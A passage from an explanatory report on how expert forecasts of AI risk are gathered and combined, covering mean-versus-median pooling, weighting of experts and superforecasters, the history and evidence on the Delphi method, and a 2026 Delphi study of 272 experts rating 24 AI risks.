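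That test covered the first three surveys, which were about AI's progress, its use in science and its adoption. Ties to a movement concerned about extinction could matter much more for a question about catastrophe, which the institute first asked the panel in 2026. The organizers also define the ties broadly, counting anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. Giving this group less weight reduces the enthusiasm bias, but it also reduces the influence of some of the people who know the arguments best.

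The differences between LEAP's professions are small and rarely statistically significant, so replacing some economists with computer scientists would hardly change the medians on AI progress. The panel's three main groups differ more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the following answers from the April and May 2026 survey.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
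|---|---|---|---|
| Share expecting AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Share expecting AI to make people better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| Share expecting AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |
| Median year for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

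In earlier surveys, when experts and superforecasters disagreed, the experts usually expected faster progress. On software tasks, the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts. They have also moved further on AI's overall importance, which the institute measures on the Technological Richter Scale, the writer Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society, which runs up to 10. Among people who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters' average for AI in 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The institute can attribute these shifts to changes of mind because it compared answers from the same people. A shift between two AI Impacts surveys may come partly from a different set of respondents.

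*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that LEAP's experts gave an AI-caused catastrophe a 0.3% chance by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. These figures are lower than the AI researchers' 5%, but the panel is only one of the differences. LEAP's question has a deadline and a defined death toll, and its panelists can win prizes for accuracy on questions that resolve.

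### Mean or median

The 5% and 16.2% figures in the AI Impacts survey are the median and mean of the same 1,321 answers to the same question. Suppose a panel of ten people answered 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 70%. The median, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, is 5%. The mean is 16.4%, and the two highest answers account for almost three quarters of it. If the person at 70% changed their answer to 20%, the mean would fall to 11.4% and the median would stay at 5%.

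The median better describes what a typical researcher thinks, and a few careless or extreme answers cannot move it much. But it ignores how far above it the higher estimates are, which is strange for a measure of risk. A regulator who considers each researcher equally likely to be right should, by the ordinary rules of probability, use the mean, 16.2%, as their own estimate. This argument assumes that every answer is a considered estimate, but someone who types 50% to express "I don't know" raises the mean as much as someone with a detailed argument for 50%.

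Averaging can mislead even when every forecaster is well calibrated. Suppose an event starts at even odds, and two forecasters each have a separate piece of evidence that justifies 80%. Someone who knew both pieces would say 94%, but the average of the two forecasts is 80%. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge this problem with simple pooling, but note that the plain median performs well in many settings. Researchers could check the outcomes in those settings, so the finding may not carry over to human extinction.

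Medians also have the practical defect that they may not add up to 100%. When AI Impacts asked respondents to divide 100% among five outcomes, the academics' five medians added up to only 75%. For questions of this type, LEAP's organizers report means, which always add up to 100%.

### Whose answers should count for more?

When every panelist's answer gets equal weight, each group's influence depends on how many of its members were recruited. If an organizer recruits three experts for every superforecaster and averages all the answers, the experts have three quarters of the influence. LEAP's organizers avoid part of this problem by giving the four professions equal weight, even though the panel has many more policy specialists than economists.

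The alternative is to give more weight to people who perform better. In the best-known method, the classical model developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, experts first answer test questions whose answers the organizers know and the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, chosen so that the truth should fall below the low one 5% of the time and above the high one 5% of the time. With 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about one true answer below the range and one above it. An expert who finds five below and five above is badly overconfident, since a well-calibrated person would do that badly only about once in 7,000 tries.

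Cooke's calibration score is this kind of probability. The model multiplies it by an informativeness score, which rewards narrow ranges, so that experts can't earn a high weight by giving ranges too wide to be wrong. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff still take part, but their answers get no weight in the combined result.

The effect of weights on AI risk is easy to see with the median estimates of AI-caused extinction by 2100 from the 2022 tournament, 3% among domain experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. If *w* is the experts' share of the weight, the combined estimate is

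*w* × 3% + (1 − *w*) × 0.38%.

Averaging the two groups' forecasts with equal weights gives 1.69%. Weighting the experts 3 to 1 gives 2.35%, and weighting the superforecasters 3 to 1 gives 1.04%. Reversing the weights changes the answer by a factor of about 2.3, much less than the eightfold gap between the groups. Multiplying the two forecasts and taking the square root treats a doubling as equally important at any level of risk. With equal weights, this gives 1.07%, almost the same as the ordinary average weighted 3 to 1 toward the superforecasters.

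Organizers could in theory weight forecasters by track record, but the result would depend on which record they used. Superforecasters would get most of the weight if it were based on the geopolitical questions they are known for, but might not if it were based on recent AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of developments and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less.

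The experts' forecasts can be far off. In late 2025 LEAP's median expert predicted that the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Even a perfect record of predicting what AI can do would not show that the same people are good at judging how governments, companies and AI systems will behave in a crisis, and there is no set of past AI catastrophes on which to test them.

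How much a track record should count depends partly on the purpose of the exercise. When the aim is prediction, no one is entitled to a place on the panel, so members can be chosen for their past accuracy. Averaging many people's answers cancels the errors that differ between them but leaves the errors they share. The AI Impacts sample is so large that chance sampling error in its 16.2% mean is only about 0.6 percentage points. But if AI researchers as a group hold a mistaken assumption, surveying more of them would not correct it. A small panel with a good record on relevant questions could do better.

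If governments are meant to accept the result, it matters a great deal who is left out, as the early challenges to the UN climate panel's reports showed. An official can point to a broad panel, such as the 272 international experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, when people ask whether their country or discipline was represented. With a panel of superforecasters, the official has to explain what superforecasters are and why their lack of AI credentials doesn't matter.

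LEAP's organizers want its forecasts to be credible both as a summary of expert opinion and as predictions. They call their expert sample representative only in the narrow sense that it matches a list of people policymakers would consult. They also score the panelists and plan to examine what the most accurate ones believe. For now they publish separate figures for experts, superforecasters and the public. Readers can therefore see how the groups disagree, but a policymaker who needs a single number still has to decide how much weight to give each group.

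## How does a Delphi study produce agreement, and does agreement bring accuracy?

The AI Impacts survey and LEAP collect people's answers and then combine them. In a Delphi study, panelists see a summary of the group's answers and can move toward it, so they do part of the combining themselves. Their final answers are usually closer together than their first ones. Researchers have argued since the 1970s about how much of that movement is learning.

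### From bomb estimates to a general method

The Delphi method goes back to around 1951, when Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the US Air Force, asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-sized atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. Four were economists, and the others were a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, their first answers ran from 50 to 5,000 bombs, so the highest was 100 times the lowest. After further rounds of questionnaires, the answers ran from 167 to 360, and the highest was about twice the lowest.

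RAND kept its report on the experiment secret for ten years. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) then described the experiment publicly in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, and gave its purpose as "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts". The experiment could demonstrate consensus but not reliability, because the number the experts converged on could only be checked in a war that has not been fought.

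*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) describes three features of the procedure. The first is anonymity. Panelists answer a questionnaire in private and do not know who gave which answer, so senior or talkative members have less influence over the rest. The second is controlled feedback, which cuts out much of what people discuss in meetings, such as their own interests and those of their group. The third is a statistical summary, in which the group's answer is the median or mean of the final round, so every panelist's opinion counts and nobody has to put their name to a joint text.

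*Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) describes the classical form of a Delphi study. In an open first round, panelists write down which issues they think matter. The organizers turn these into a questionnaire that asks for numbers. They then send back the median and the quartiles, the two values that mark off the middle half of the answers, and invite everyone to answer again. They repeat this until the answers stop changing much. Most organizers now write the questions themselves and stop after two or three rounds.

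In the version of Delphi described in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967), the organizers invite panelists whose answers fall outside the middle half of the panel's answers to defend or reconsider them. This draws out arguments that the rest of the panel may not have heard. It also makes dissent more work than agreement, because panelists near the median can keep their answers without explaining them.

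In Dalkey's experience, panelists accept the result of a Delphi exercise more readily than a consensus from direct discussion, which he considered an advantage where policy depends on the group's acceptance. He also noted that the systematic procedure makes the result seem objective, an appearance he said "may or may not be spurious". A result can be accepted and seem objective without being accurate.

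### Delphi studies that look for disagreement

In 1970 Murray Turoff proposed a variant, the policy Delphi, for questions that have no single correct answer. Its organizers recruit people who are likely to disagree and try to bring out the full range of options and the assumptions behind them. The study succeeds even if the panelists end up as far apart as they began, provided they can now explain why they disagree.

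Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, used a policy Delphi to study the future of AI regulation in Europe. In April 2024 they invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions. Twenty-two answered the first questionnaire and 19 answered the second, but only 12 answered both. This would be a serious flaw in a consensus-seeking study, because the second round would no longer show how the first panel's views had changed. Ojanen and colleagues let newcomers join the second round to hear more views. They also shared only general findings from the first round, so participants had no detailed group answer to move toward.

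The panel rated many developments twice, once for how likely they were and once for how desirable. Of the panelists, 86% thought it desirable to have robust global governance of AI by the end of the decade, but only 28% thought it likely. A single question about support for global governance would have missed that gap. Panelists also gave similar ratings to the risks of AI, which an organizer could have mistaken for agreement, but their written comments showed that some were thinking of harm to society in the near or middle term and others of humanity's long-term survival.

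Some Delphi studies fall outside both types because they ask for priorities. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) used one to decide which questions AI forecasting researchers should work on. Of the 32 experts invited, 15 proposed questions and methods, and 12 of those 15 then rated the pooled list for importance and feasibility. No later event can show that a research question deserved a 4 out of 5 for importance, so the value of such a study depends on whether the field finds the ranking useful.

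### What counts as agreement

A study that reports consensus needs a consensus threshold, the rule for deciding whether its panel agrees, and organizers choose their own. Ojanen and colleagues took theirs from a paper in a nursing research journal. For each question with a five-point scale, they found the two neighboring points that together drew the most answers. They called the consensus high if those two points held more than 80% of the answers, medium if they held more than 70%, and low if they held more than 60%.

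Whether a panel has reached consensus can depend on the rule used to define it. One question was whether governments would severely restrict ever larger AI models on safety grounds in the next few years. About 5% of the panel answered very unlikely, 41% unlikely, 41% neutral and 9% likely. Ojanen and colleagues recorded this as a high consensus. The table shows the results of applying their rule and three others to the same answers.

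| Rule for consensus | How the answers fare | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Two neighboring points hold more than 80% of answers | 82% chose "unlikely" or "neutral" | High consensus |
| More than 60% fall on the same side of neutral | 46% chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely" | No consensus |
| The middle half of answers spans no more than one point | It runs from "unlikely" to "neutral" | Consensus |
| Answers stop changing between rounds | The team asked this question only once | No verdict possible |

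The first rule puts people who take no side in the same group as people who doubt that restrictions will come. In a panel this small, one answer can also change the verdict. If one of the 22 panelists had switched from "neutral" to "likely", the share would have fallen from 82% to 77% and the verdict from high to medium.

The classical reason to stop a Delphi study is stability, the rule in the last row, which does not require agreement. If half a panel puts a risk at 5%, the other half puts it at 50%, and no one has changed their forecast since the previous round, the panel is stable but divided. Rowe and Wright think it would be a mistake to hold more rounds to try to force a consensus on people who have fundamental reasons for their different forecasts. An organizer who has promised to continue until the panel reaches a threshold of agreement can't use stability as a reason to stop.

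### Why the answers move together

The best reason for a panelist to change a forecast is that someone else on the panel knows something useful. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright gave one group of panelists the average of the others' forecasts, a second group the others' reasons without the averages, and a third group only the chance to answer again. The panelists who read reasons were the least inclined to change their forecasts, but when they did, they tended to move toward the truth, and their accuracy improved the most. The other two groups made larger changes, which did not tend to improve their forecasts.

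People tend to move their estimates toward a group's median even when they are given no reasons for it. In 1968 Dalkey and his colleagues at RAND tested 14 groups of 11 to 30 students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles. The students estimated almanac figures, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965, then saw their group's median and quartiles and answered again. The further a student's first answer was from the median, the more likely the student was to change it, and the larger the change tended to be.

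Dalkey describes a strong pull on the students' answers toward the median and a weaker pull toward the true answer, which they had not been shown. Among students whose answers were equally far from the median, those further from the true answer changed theirs more. He suggests that some of the group's knowledge does not come out in the first round, though he could not tell from his data how a second round brings it out.

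Moving toward the median can be sensible. A student who has no idea how many telephones there were in Africa should treat the other students' guesses as evidence. But Rowe and Wright point out that if the others are guessing too, the group may end up no more accurate than it started.

*Delphi Assessment* (Sackman 1974), a harsh critique from within RAND, compares convergence in Delphi studies with an experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif. People sat in a dark room and judged how far a point of light had moved. The light was stationary but appeared to drift in the dark. People who judged alone gave very different answers, but groups of two or three who heard one another's judgments soon converged on a shared but false figure.

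The comparison is suggestive, but Sherif's subjects heard each other in person, whereas Delphi panelists are anonymous partly to weaken that kind of pressure. Sherif's subjects also had no knowledge relevant to their task, while experts on AI know at least something about theirs. Sackman's other explanation is that by the third or fourth round, even stubborn panelists give in to spare everyone another pass through the same questionnaire.

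Information narrows the spread of answers whether it is true or false. In another experiment that Sackman describes, the psychologist Douglas McGregor asked 246 people in 1936 to predict the next year's membership of the US Communist Party. The middle half of their answers ran from 100,000 to 1,000,000. After he gave them past membership figures that were five times too high, the middle half narrowed to between 160,000 and 180,000. A separate group that saw the correct figures settled between 33,000 and 38,000, which was close to the truth.

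### The arithmetic of agreement

A short calculation explains how panelists can become more accurate while the panel becomes less accurate. Let *m* be the mean of the panel's estimates and *t* the true value. Each estimate *x* misses the truth by (*x* − *m*) + (*m* − *t*). If we square this and average over the panel, the cross term disappears, because the gaps between the estimates and their own mean add up to zero. What remains is

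average of (*x* − *t*)² = (*m* − *t*)² + average of (*x* − *m*)².

The last term is the variance, which measures how spread out the estimates are. Rearranging the identity shows that the squared error of the panel's mean equals the panelists' average squared error minus the variance. Variance is never negative, so the mean's squared error is never larger than that average.

Suppose five panelists estimate 4, 6, 10, 16 and 34. They see the median, 10, and each moves halfway toward it. The table shows what happens if the true value is 20 and if it is 8.

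| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 4, 6, 10, 16, 34 | 7, 8, 10, 13, 22 |
| Variance | 116.8 | 29.2 |
| Mean | 14 | 12 |
| Average individual squared error if the truth is 20 | 152.8 | 93.2 |
| Squared error of the mean if the truth is 20 | 36 | 64 |
| Average individual squared error if the truth is 8 | 152.8 | 45.2 |
| Squared error of the mean if the truth is 8 | 36 | 16 |

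In the second round, the panel's mean drops from 14 to 12 as the panelist at 34 moves most of the way back toward the group. The drop makes the mean more accurate if the truth is below 13, such as 8, and less accurate if it is above. If the truth is 20, the mean gets worse because that panelist had been pulling it in the right direction. Whether the truth is 8 or 20, the variance falls by three quarters and the individuals are much more accurate on average. The organizers see identical answers in both cases, so they can't tell from the convergence which case they are in.

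The median stays at 10 throughout. Dalkey noticed that panelists moving toward the median cannot change it unless some of them cross to the other side. His groups' medians did change, so simple convergence cannot be the full explanation.

Part of his explanation is that the people who keep their answers, whom he calls holdouts, tend to know more. In the first round, they were usually more accurate than the students who later changed their answers. Suppose that in the example the panelists at 16 and 34 have good reasons to keep their estimates, while those at 4 and 6 move halfway to the median. The estimates are then 7, 8, 10, 16 and 34, and their mean is 15, which is closer to a truth of 20 than the original 14. Feedback helps here because it moves the people who were less sure. It would make the mean less accurate if the best-informed panelists were the ones who moved, out of politeness.

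The spread can also shrink without anyone changing their mind. If the panelist at 34 drops out after the first round and the others repeat their answers, the variance falls from 116.8 to 21. The mean falls to 9, which is close if the true value is 8 and far off if it is 20. Rowe and Wright note that some panelists tend to leave after each round. Accuracy should improve if the worst forecasters leave, but those who leave may instead be the busiest or the least patient. If dissenters leave because they are tired, the spread also shrinks, and a report that gives only the final round would make their departure look like agreement.

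Disagreement helps the mean only to the extent that people's errors point in different directions and cancel out. The identity does not prove that disagreement makes a panel accurate, because variance and individual error usually rise together. Adding someone who guesses wildly, for example, raises both.

Estimates of AI risk tend to be lopsided, like those in the invented example. Suppose the organizers of the AI Impacts survey had shown researchers the 5% median for extinction or disempowerment, and each researcher had moved halfway toward it without learning anything about AI. The median would have stayed at 5%, and the mean would have fallen from 16.2% to 10.6%. If the researchers had seen the mean instead and done the same, the mean would have stayed at 16.2% and the median would have risen to 10.6%.

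### What the experiments found

Dalkey's main test compared each group's median before and after feedback on 220 questions. The median moved closer to the truth on 89 of them, moved away on 51 and stayed the same on 80. A split this uneven would rarely happen by chance, and no group's median worsened more often than it improved. But the gain in accuracy was small compared with the drop in spread, and Dalkey concluded that the groups had converged too much. He also found that when a group's first median was already very accurate, any change was likely to make it worse.

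Dalkey also compared questionnaires with meetings, which Delphi was meant to replace. Ten graduate students, in two groups of five, answered some questions by questionnaire and others in discussion. The questionnaire median was more accurate on 13 of the 20 questions and the discussed consensus on 7, a gap that chance could easily produce. In a study by Campbell that Dalkey cites, groups forecast 16 economic indices. The Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 of them than groups that could work however they liked, and less accurate on 2. When two of the Delphi groups then met face to face to agree on answers, most of their answers got worse.

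Five years later Sackman recommended that governments and companies stop using the method until experiments had shown it to be sound. He had reviewed about 150 Delphi studies and related papers and compared the method with professional standards for questionnaires. He objected that organizers rarely defined an expert, that questions about complex future events were too vague to have one meaning, and that charts of the middle half of the answers left out the other half of the panel. He also timed himself as a panelist in a Canadian study of home communication services, whose organizers had said that the 207 questions should take no more than an hour. He finished in 65 minutes, at about 19 seconds a question, and told the director he had no confidence in his answers.

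Helmer called Sackman's report a "singularly vituperative attack" that rested mostly on misconceptions, and a journal devoted a whole issue to responses. *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning* (OBrien, 1978) reviews the dispute. Helmer agreed that many criticisms of Delphi were justified, but he rejected Sackman's overall case and called for much more research. Twiss, who also criticized the report, thought its conclusions lacked empirical support but could not be dismissed entirely because RAND had published them.

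OBrien concluded that the method's validity was still unestablished after 25 years. He was particularly doubtful about experts. In one study he reviewed, 26 specialists and 25 housewives made nearly the same forecasts about communication services in the home. In another, 192 engineering students gave much the same judgments about technology's effect on American values as 58 senior scientists and administrators had given earlier. These comparisons weaken the claim that expert panels offer something other groups can't, but they don't show that the experts were wrong, because the researchers compared opinions with each other and not with what later happened.

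*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed controlled studies that compared Delphi groups with statistical groups, in which researchers average the answers of people who never interact. Delphi did better in 12 studies and worse in 2, with 2 ties. This comparison matters most because it shows what Delphi's extra rounds add to plain averaging. Against ordinary discussion groups, Delphi did better in 5 studies and worse in 1, with one or two ties.

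If Delphi made no difference, each study that was not a tie would be like a coin toss. Twelve or more wins out of 14 would happen about one time in 150, so the first result is fairly strong evidence. Five or more wins out of 6 would happen about one time in nine, so the second is weak. A count of wins doesn't show how large the advantage was, and Rowe and Wright call Delphi only "somewhat more accurate" than averaging. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied the review, adds that there were few validation studies and that they often left out important details.

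This is better evidence against Sackman's broadest claim, that Delphi results are probably unreliable and invalid, than against his claim about group suggestion. Delphi can beat simple averaging even if much of the agreement it produces comes from group suggestion. Some of the improvement may also not come from feedback. Two teams, one of them Boje and Murnighan in 1982, compared Delphi groups with people who answered again without learning anything about the others' answers, and found that feedback either made no difference or made the results worse. Rowe and Wright attribute this to poor feedback, which was usually only averages, and recommend sending everyone's reasons as well, as Saeri and colleagues did.

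Not all the evidence favors having panelists share their reasons. In Dalkey's first experiment that included reasons, answers were most accurate in the second round and became less accurate afterward. He had no control group for the reasons, so he could not tell whether they caused the decline. The evidence on discussion is also mixed. Rowe and Wright reviewed six comparisons of Delphi with the nominal group technique, in which panelists discuss the question between private estimates, much as they do in the later IDEA protocol. The nominal group technique did better in two, Delphi did better in one, and the other three found no notable difference.

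The best number of rounds is also uncertain. In one study Rowe and Wright cite, quality improved up to the fourth round, then levelled off. In another, accuracy rose up to the third round, then fell. Rowe and Wright suggest that three rounds are generally enough. The studies are few and their tasks differ, but none suggests that running many rounds to bring a panel to agreement makes it more accurate.

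Panelists' knowledge seems to matter more. In a 1971 study by Jolson and Rossow, employees of a computing company and naval personnel answered questions about their own fields and about others. Their accuracy rose from round to round on questions in their own field and fell on questions outside it. In a later study, students forecast college football scores, and Delphi helped more for a game they knew a lot about. Both findings fit Dalkey's holdouts, since feedback can move a group toward its better-informed members only if the group has some.

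### Reading agreement when nobody knows the answer

The experimenters could check these forecasts against almanacs, football scores and economic figures. A panel estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe has no such check, and it is unclear which of its members would count as being in their own field. The experiments give some reason to prefer a Delphi panel's answer to the average of its first answers, but they don't show how much more accurate it is, or whether it is more accurate at all on a question like this.

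In the first rounds of Dalkey's experiments, before participants had seen each other's answers, a group's average error was roughly proportional to the spread of its answers. Agreement among people who have not consulted each other is therefore a sign that they are right, but a weak one, since the correlation between spread and error on individual questions was only 0.26. After feedback, groups were less accurate than first-round groups with the same spread. If two panels both end up between 2% and 4%, a panel that started there therefore deserves more confidence than one whose first answers ranged from 0.1% to 60%.

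Even the spread of first-round answers understates how unsure the panelists are. In two of his experiments, Dalkey asked students for a low, a middle and a high estimate and combined the ranges into one distribution for the group. This distribution was on average three times as wide as the spread of single-number answers. Panelists can give similar best guesses while each thinks the true value could be far from them.

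Dalkey hoped that organizers could reduce the median's influence on panelists while keeping the benefit of letting them reconsider their answers. He proposed telling each panelist only where their answer ranked in the group, for example that it was higher than 80% of the others. The panelist would know that most people disagreed but not what number to move toward. Organizers can already take an easier step, which Sackman wanted them to consider, and publish the full spread of first-round answers. If they also report who left before the end, readers can work out how much of the final agreement existed before the panel saw the median.

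## What did a Delphi study of 272 experts on AI risks produce?

In June 2026 Saeri and colleagues published a Delphi study in which 272 experts judged 24 AI risks. Researchers at the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the work. They wanted to know how severe each risk is, whom it threatens most and who should deal with it.

The researchers aimed to set priorities among 24 AI risks, ranging from toxic content and fraud to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. The risks come from MIT's AI Risk Repository, which sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* quotes Peter Slattery, one of the five core researchers, who says the team is pointing to what experts think deserves attention and is not claiming that "these things are definitely going to happen".

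Ranking risks is easier than forecasting them, because the order would stay the same even if every panelist overstated every risk threefold. But the team also draws conclusions from the size of the numbers. In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, says that people would treat risks this high as intolerable in nuclear power or aviation, and calls the findings "a call to arms". That argument depends on the figures being roughly right, as well as in the right order.

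### Who was on the panel

The team emailed people from a database of conference attendees, authors and referrals, and asked participants to nominate colleagues. Of the 826 people invited in these two ways, 163 (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 or so panelists (40%) signed up through a public form or came through professional networks, so their response rate can't be calculated. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer to rate AI risks may be more worried than other experts.

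Panelists needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions, and 228 had both. They came from 37 countries. Of the 211 who gave a region, 167 were from North America or Europe, 17 from Asia, three from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Africa. This imbalance matters for a study meant to guide governments, given the early complaints about the UN climate panel. Universities and other research organizations employed about two thirds of those who named an employer. Twelve panelists worked for governments and nine for frontier AI companies.

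The paper has 188 coauthors, many of whom also served on the panel. If all the coauthors outside the core team were panelists, about two thirds of the panel are coauthors. Coauthorship is a reasonable reward for completing three long questionnaires, and it gives the results many public supporters, but it does not reward accuracy. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the bank did not influence the collection, analysis or reporting of the data. Two coauthors list the bank as their employer.

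The researchers chose domain experts over proven forecasters because they thought telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that generalists lack. They accept that their panelists may be less well calibrated. Each panelist rated severity only for the risks in which they claimed expertise, so a privacy specialist might never have compared privacy with bioweapons. Comparisons between fields therefore rely on the averages of different groups, which ranged from 34 people for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Some groups may be more inclined than others to see their own subject as dangerous.

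### Three rounds in late 2025

The study held rounds in September, October and November 2025. For each risk, panelists spread 100 points over five levels of harm (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic) to show how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. They did this once for a "business as usual" scenario, in which nobody adds new measures against AI risks, and once for a scenario with "pragmatic" measures.

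Between rounds, the team showed panelists histograms of the group's answers, the anonymous written comments and an AI-generated summary of the comments. A summary can push people toward one view. For example, panelists read in one summary that "skepticism dominates" about whether pragmatic measures would control misaligned AI.

The team claims anonymity as the method's main advantage. MIT Sloan says that collecting answers anonymously and reporting them only in aggregate limits the influence of individual interests. Anonymity also let panelists disagree bluntly. One panelist, who thought every kind of organization was highly vulnerable to false information, wrote that this might not be the consensus but refused to change the rating.

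The published results do not show how far the panel converged. None of the supplement's 14 files compares answers between rounds. The project's interactive charts page, MIT's *Severity & Concern*, describes ways to switch between scenarios and levels of harm, but not between rounds. Readers can't tell whether a final average of 21% started at 15% or 30%, or whether the spread around it narrowed.

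The published comments show that some panelists changed their ratings. One raised the rating for schools' vulnerability to networks of interacting AI agents from minimal to high after reading others' comments. Another raised the severity rating for competition between AI developers. But the team picked three to five comments per risk for qualities such as clarity and distinctness, so the comments can't show how common such changes were.

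The team also filled in panelists' earlier answers for them in the later rounds, to save effort. Panelists could therefore keep an unusual answer by doing nothing, whereas in the version of Delphi that Helmer described, they had to defend or reconsider it. This probably weakened the pressure to move toward the group's answers. It also makes an unchanged answer hard to interpret, because the panelist may have reconsidered it or just clicked past the question. Of the 272 panelists, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

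### The headline numbers

Under business as usual, the panel's average probability of catastrophe by 2030 was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, plus AI misalignment, meaning AI that acts against human goals.

| Risk | Panelists claiming expertise | Catastrophe, business as usual | Catastrophe, pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
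| Dangerous AI capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | about 17% | 7% |
| AI misalignment | 125 | about 17% | 9% |
| False or misleading information | 71 | 12.8% | between 5% and 10% |

The 95% intervals around these averages are wide, running from 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks, from 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralization, and from 8.9% to 18.1% for false information. The team calculated them by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the panel's answers and measuring how much the average varies. The intervals show how much the averages might vary with another group of similar experts, but they don't account for the possibility that such experts are wrong as a group. Because the intervals overlap, the order of neighboring risks is uncertain. The count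 of 18 is also uncertain, since at least one of those risks has an interval that extends below 10%.

Panelists gave misalignment a higher chance of catastrophe than false information, yet only false information made the top five. The team ranked risks by average severity on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophe), so the step from negligible to minor harm counts as much as the step from severe harm to catastrophe. For example, a risk with half its points on substantial harm (3) and half on severe harm (4) would score 3.5. A risk with 20 points on minor harm (2), 60 on substantial harm and 20 on catastrophe would score 3.2 and rank lower, despite a one-in-five chance of catastrophe. Sorting the risks by probability of catastrophe would be more useful to someone who mainly wants to prevent catastrophes.

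The panel expected pragmatic measures to reduce the severity of every risk. Five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm at 12%, and inequality and power centralization at 11%. This list differs from the original top five, and competitive dynamics dropped from about 17% to 7%. If governments are likely to take these measures anyway, the new list is the better guide to what needs more effort.

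Some of these positions are fragile because they come from smaller groups. Thirty-four people rated environmental harm, so one panelist changing an answer from 100% to 0% would lower the average from 12% to about 9%.

### What panelists counted as a catastrophe

A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or harm of similar scale to rights, democracy, privacy or the environment. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described the weapons figure as a one-in-five chance of harm that could kill millions, but $100 billion in losses would also have counted.

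These thresholds differ greatly in severity. Several hurricanes since 2005 have each cost the United States more than $100 billion, and none killed close to a million people. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that a permanent authoritarian takeover might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. The scale also had a gap between severe financial harm, which ended at $10 billion, and catastrophic harm, which began at $100 billion. The team had raised the lower limit of catastrophe from $10 billion after a pilot test because some AI-related losses already exceeded that amount each year. One panelist asked which level to choose for a loss between the two figures, but the published scale doesn't specify one.

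The panelists' comments show a bigger ambiguity. Some treated a catastrophe as a total that builds up over five years. Several compared yearly losses with a threshold of $20 billion, apparently $100 billion divided by five. One wrote that financial scams using AI had already passed that threshold. Another pointed out that a million software engineers each losing a $100,000 salary for a year would count as a catastrophe even if society as a whole were flourishing.

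On this reading, current trends may almost be enough to produce a catastrophe. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Five more years at that rate would total about $105 billion in the United States alone, though AI would be responsible for only part of it. A panelist who adds up losses this way could reasonably answer 90%, while one who pictures a single disaster with a million dead might answer 2%. If one panelist in ten answered 90% and the rest 2%, the average would be 10.8%, above the 10% line.

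Panelists also disagreed about what to compare the harm with. One described a formula for estimating kidney function that overestimates it for some patients and so delays their transplants. The panelist asked whether to attribute to an AI system with the same flaw all the resulting deaths or only those that the likely alternative would have prevented.

The results of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, which asked about a defined event, are hard to reconcile with the Delphi figures. The survey's experts gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens by then, happens by 2031. Together, these imply about a 16% chance by 2031. The Delphi panel gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe by 2030 from dangerous capabilities alone, with a death threshold 20,000 times higher.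 The Delphi study's inclusion of gradual and intangible harms may explain much of the difference, but so may the choice of panel and the rewards for accuracy.

Saeri and colleagues argue that their estimates agree with those on forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. That is a loose test, because a platform forecast of 2% and a Delphi estimate of 20% would pass it but would lead to very different policies.

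### Why nobody can score the answers

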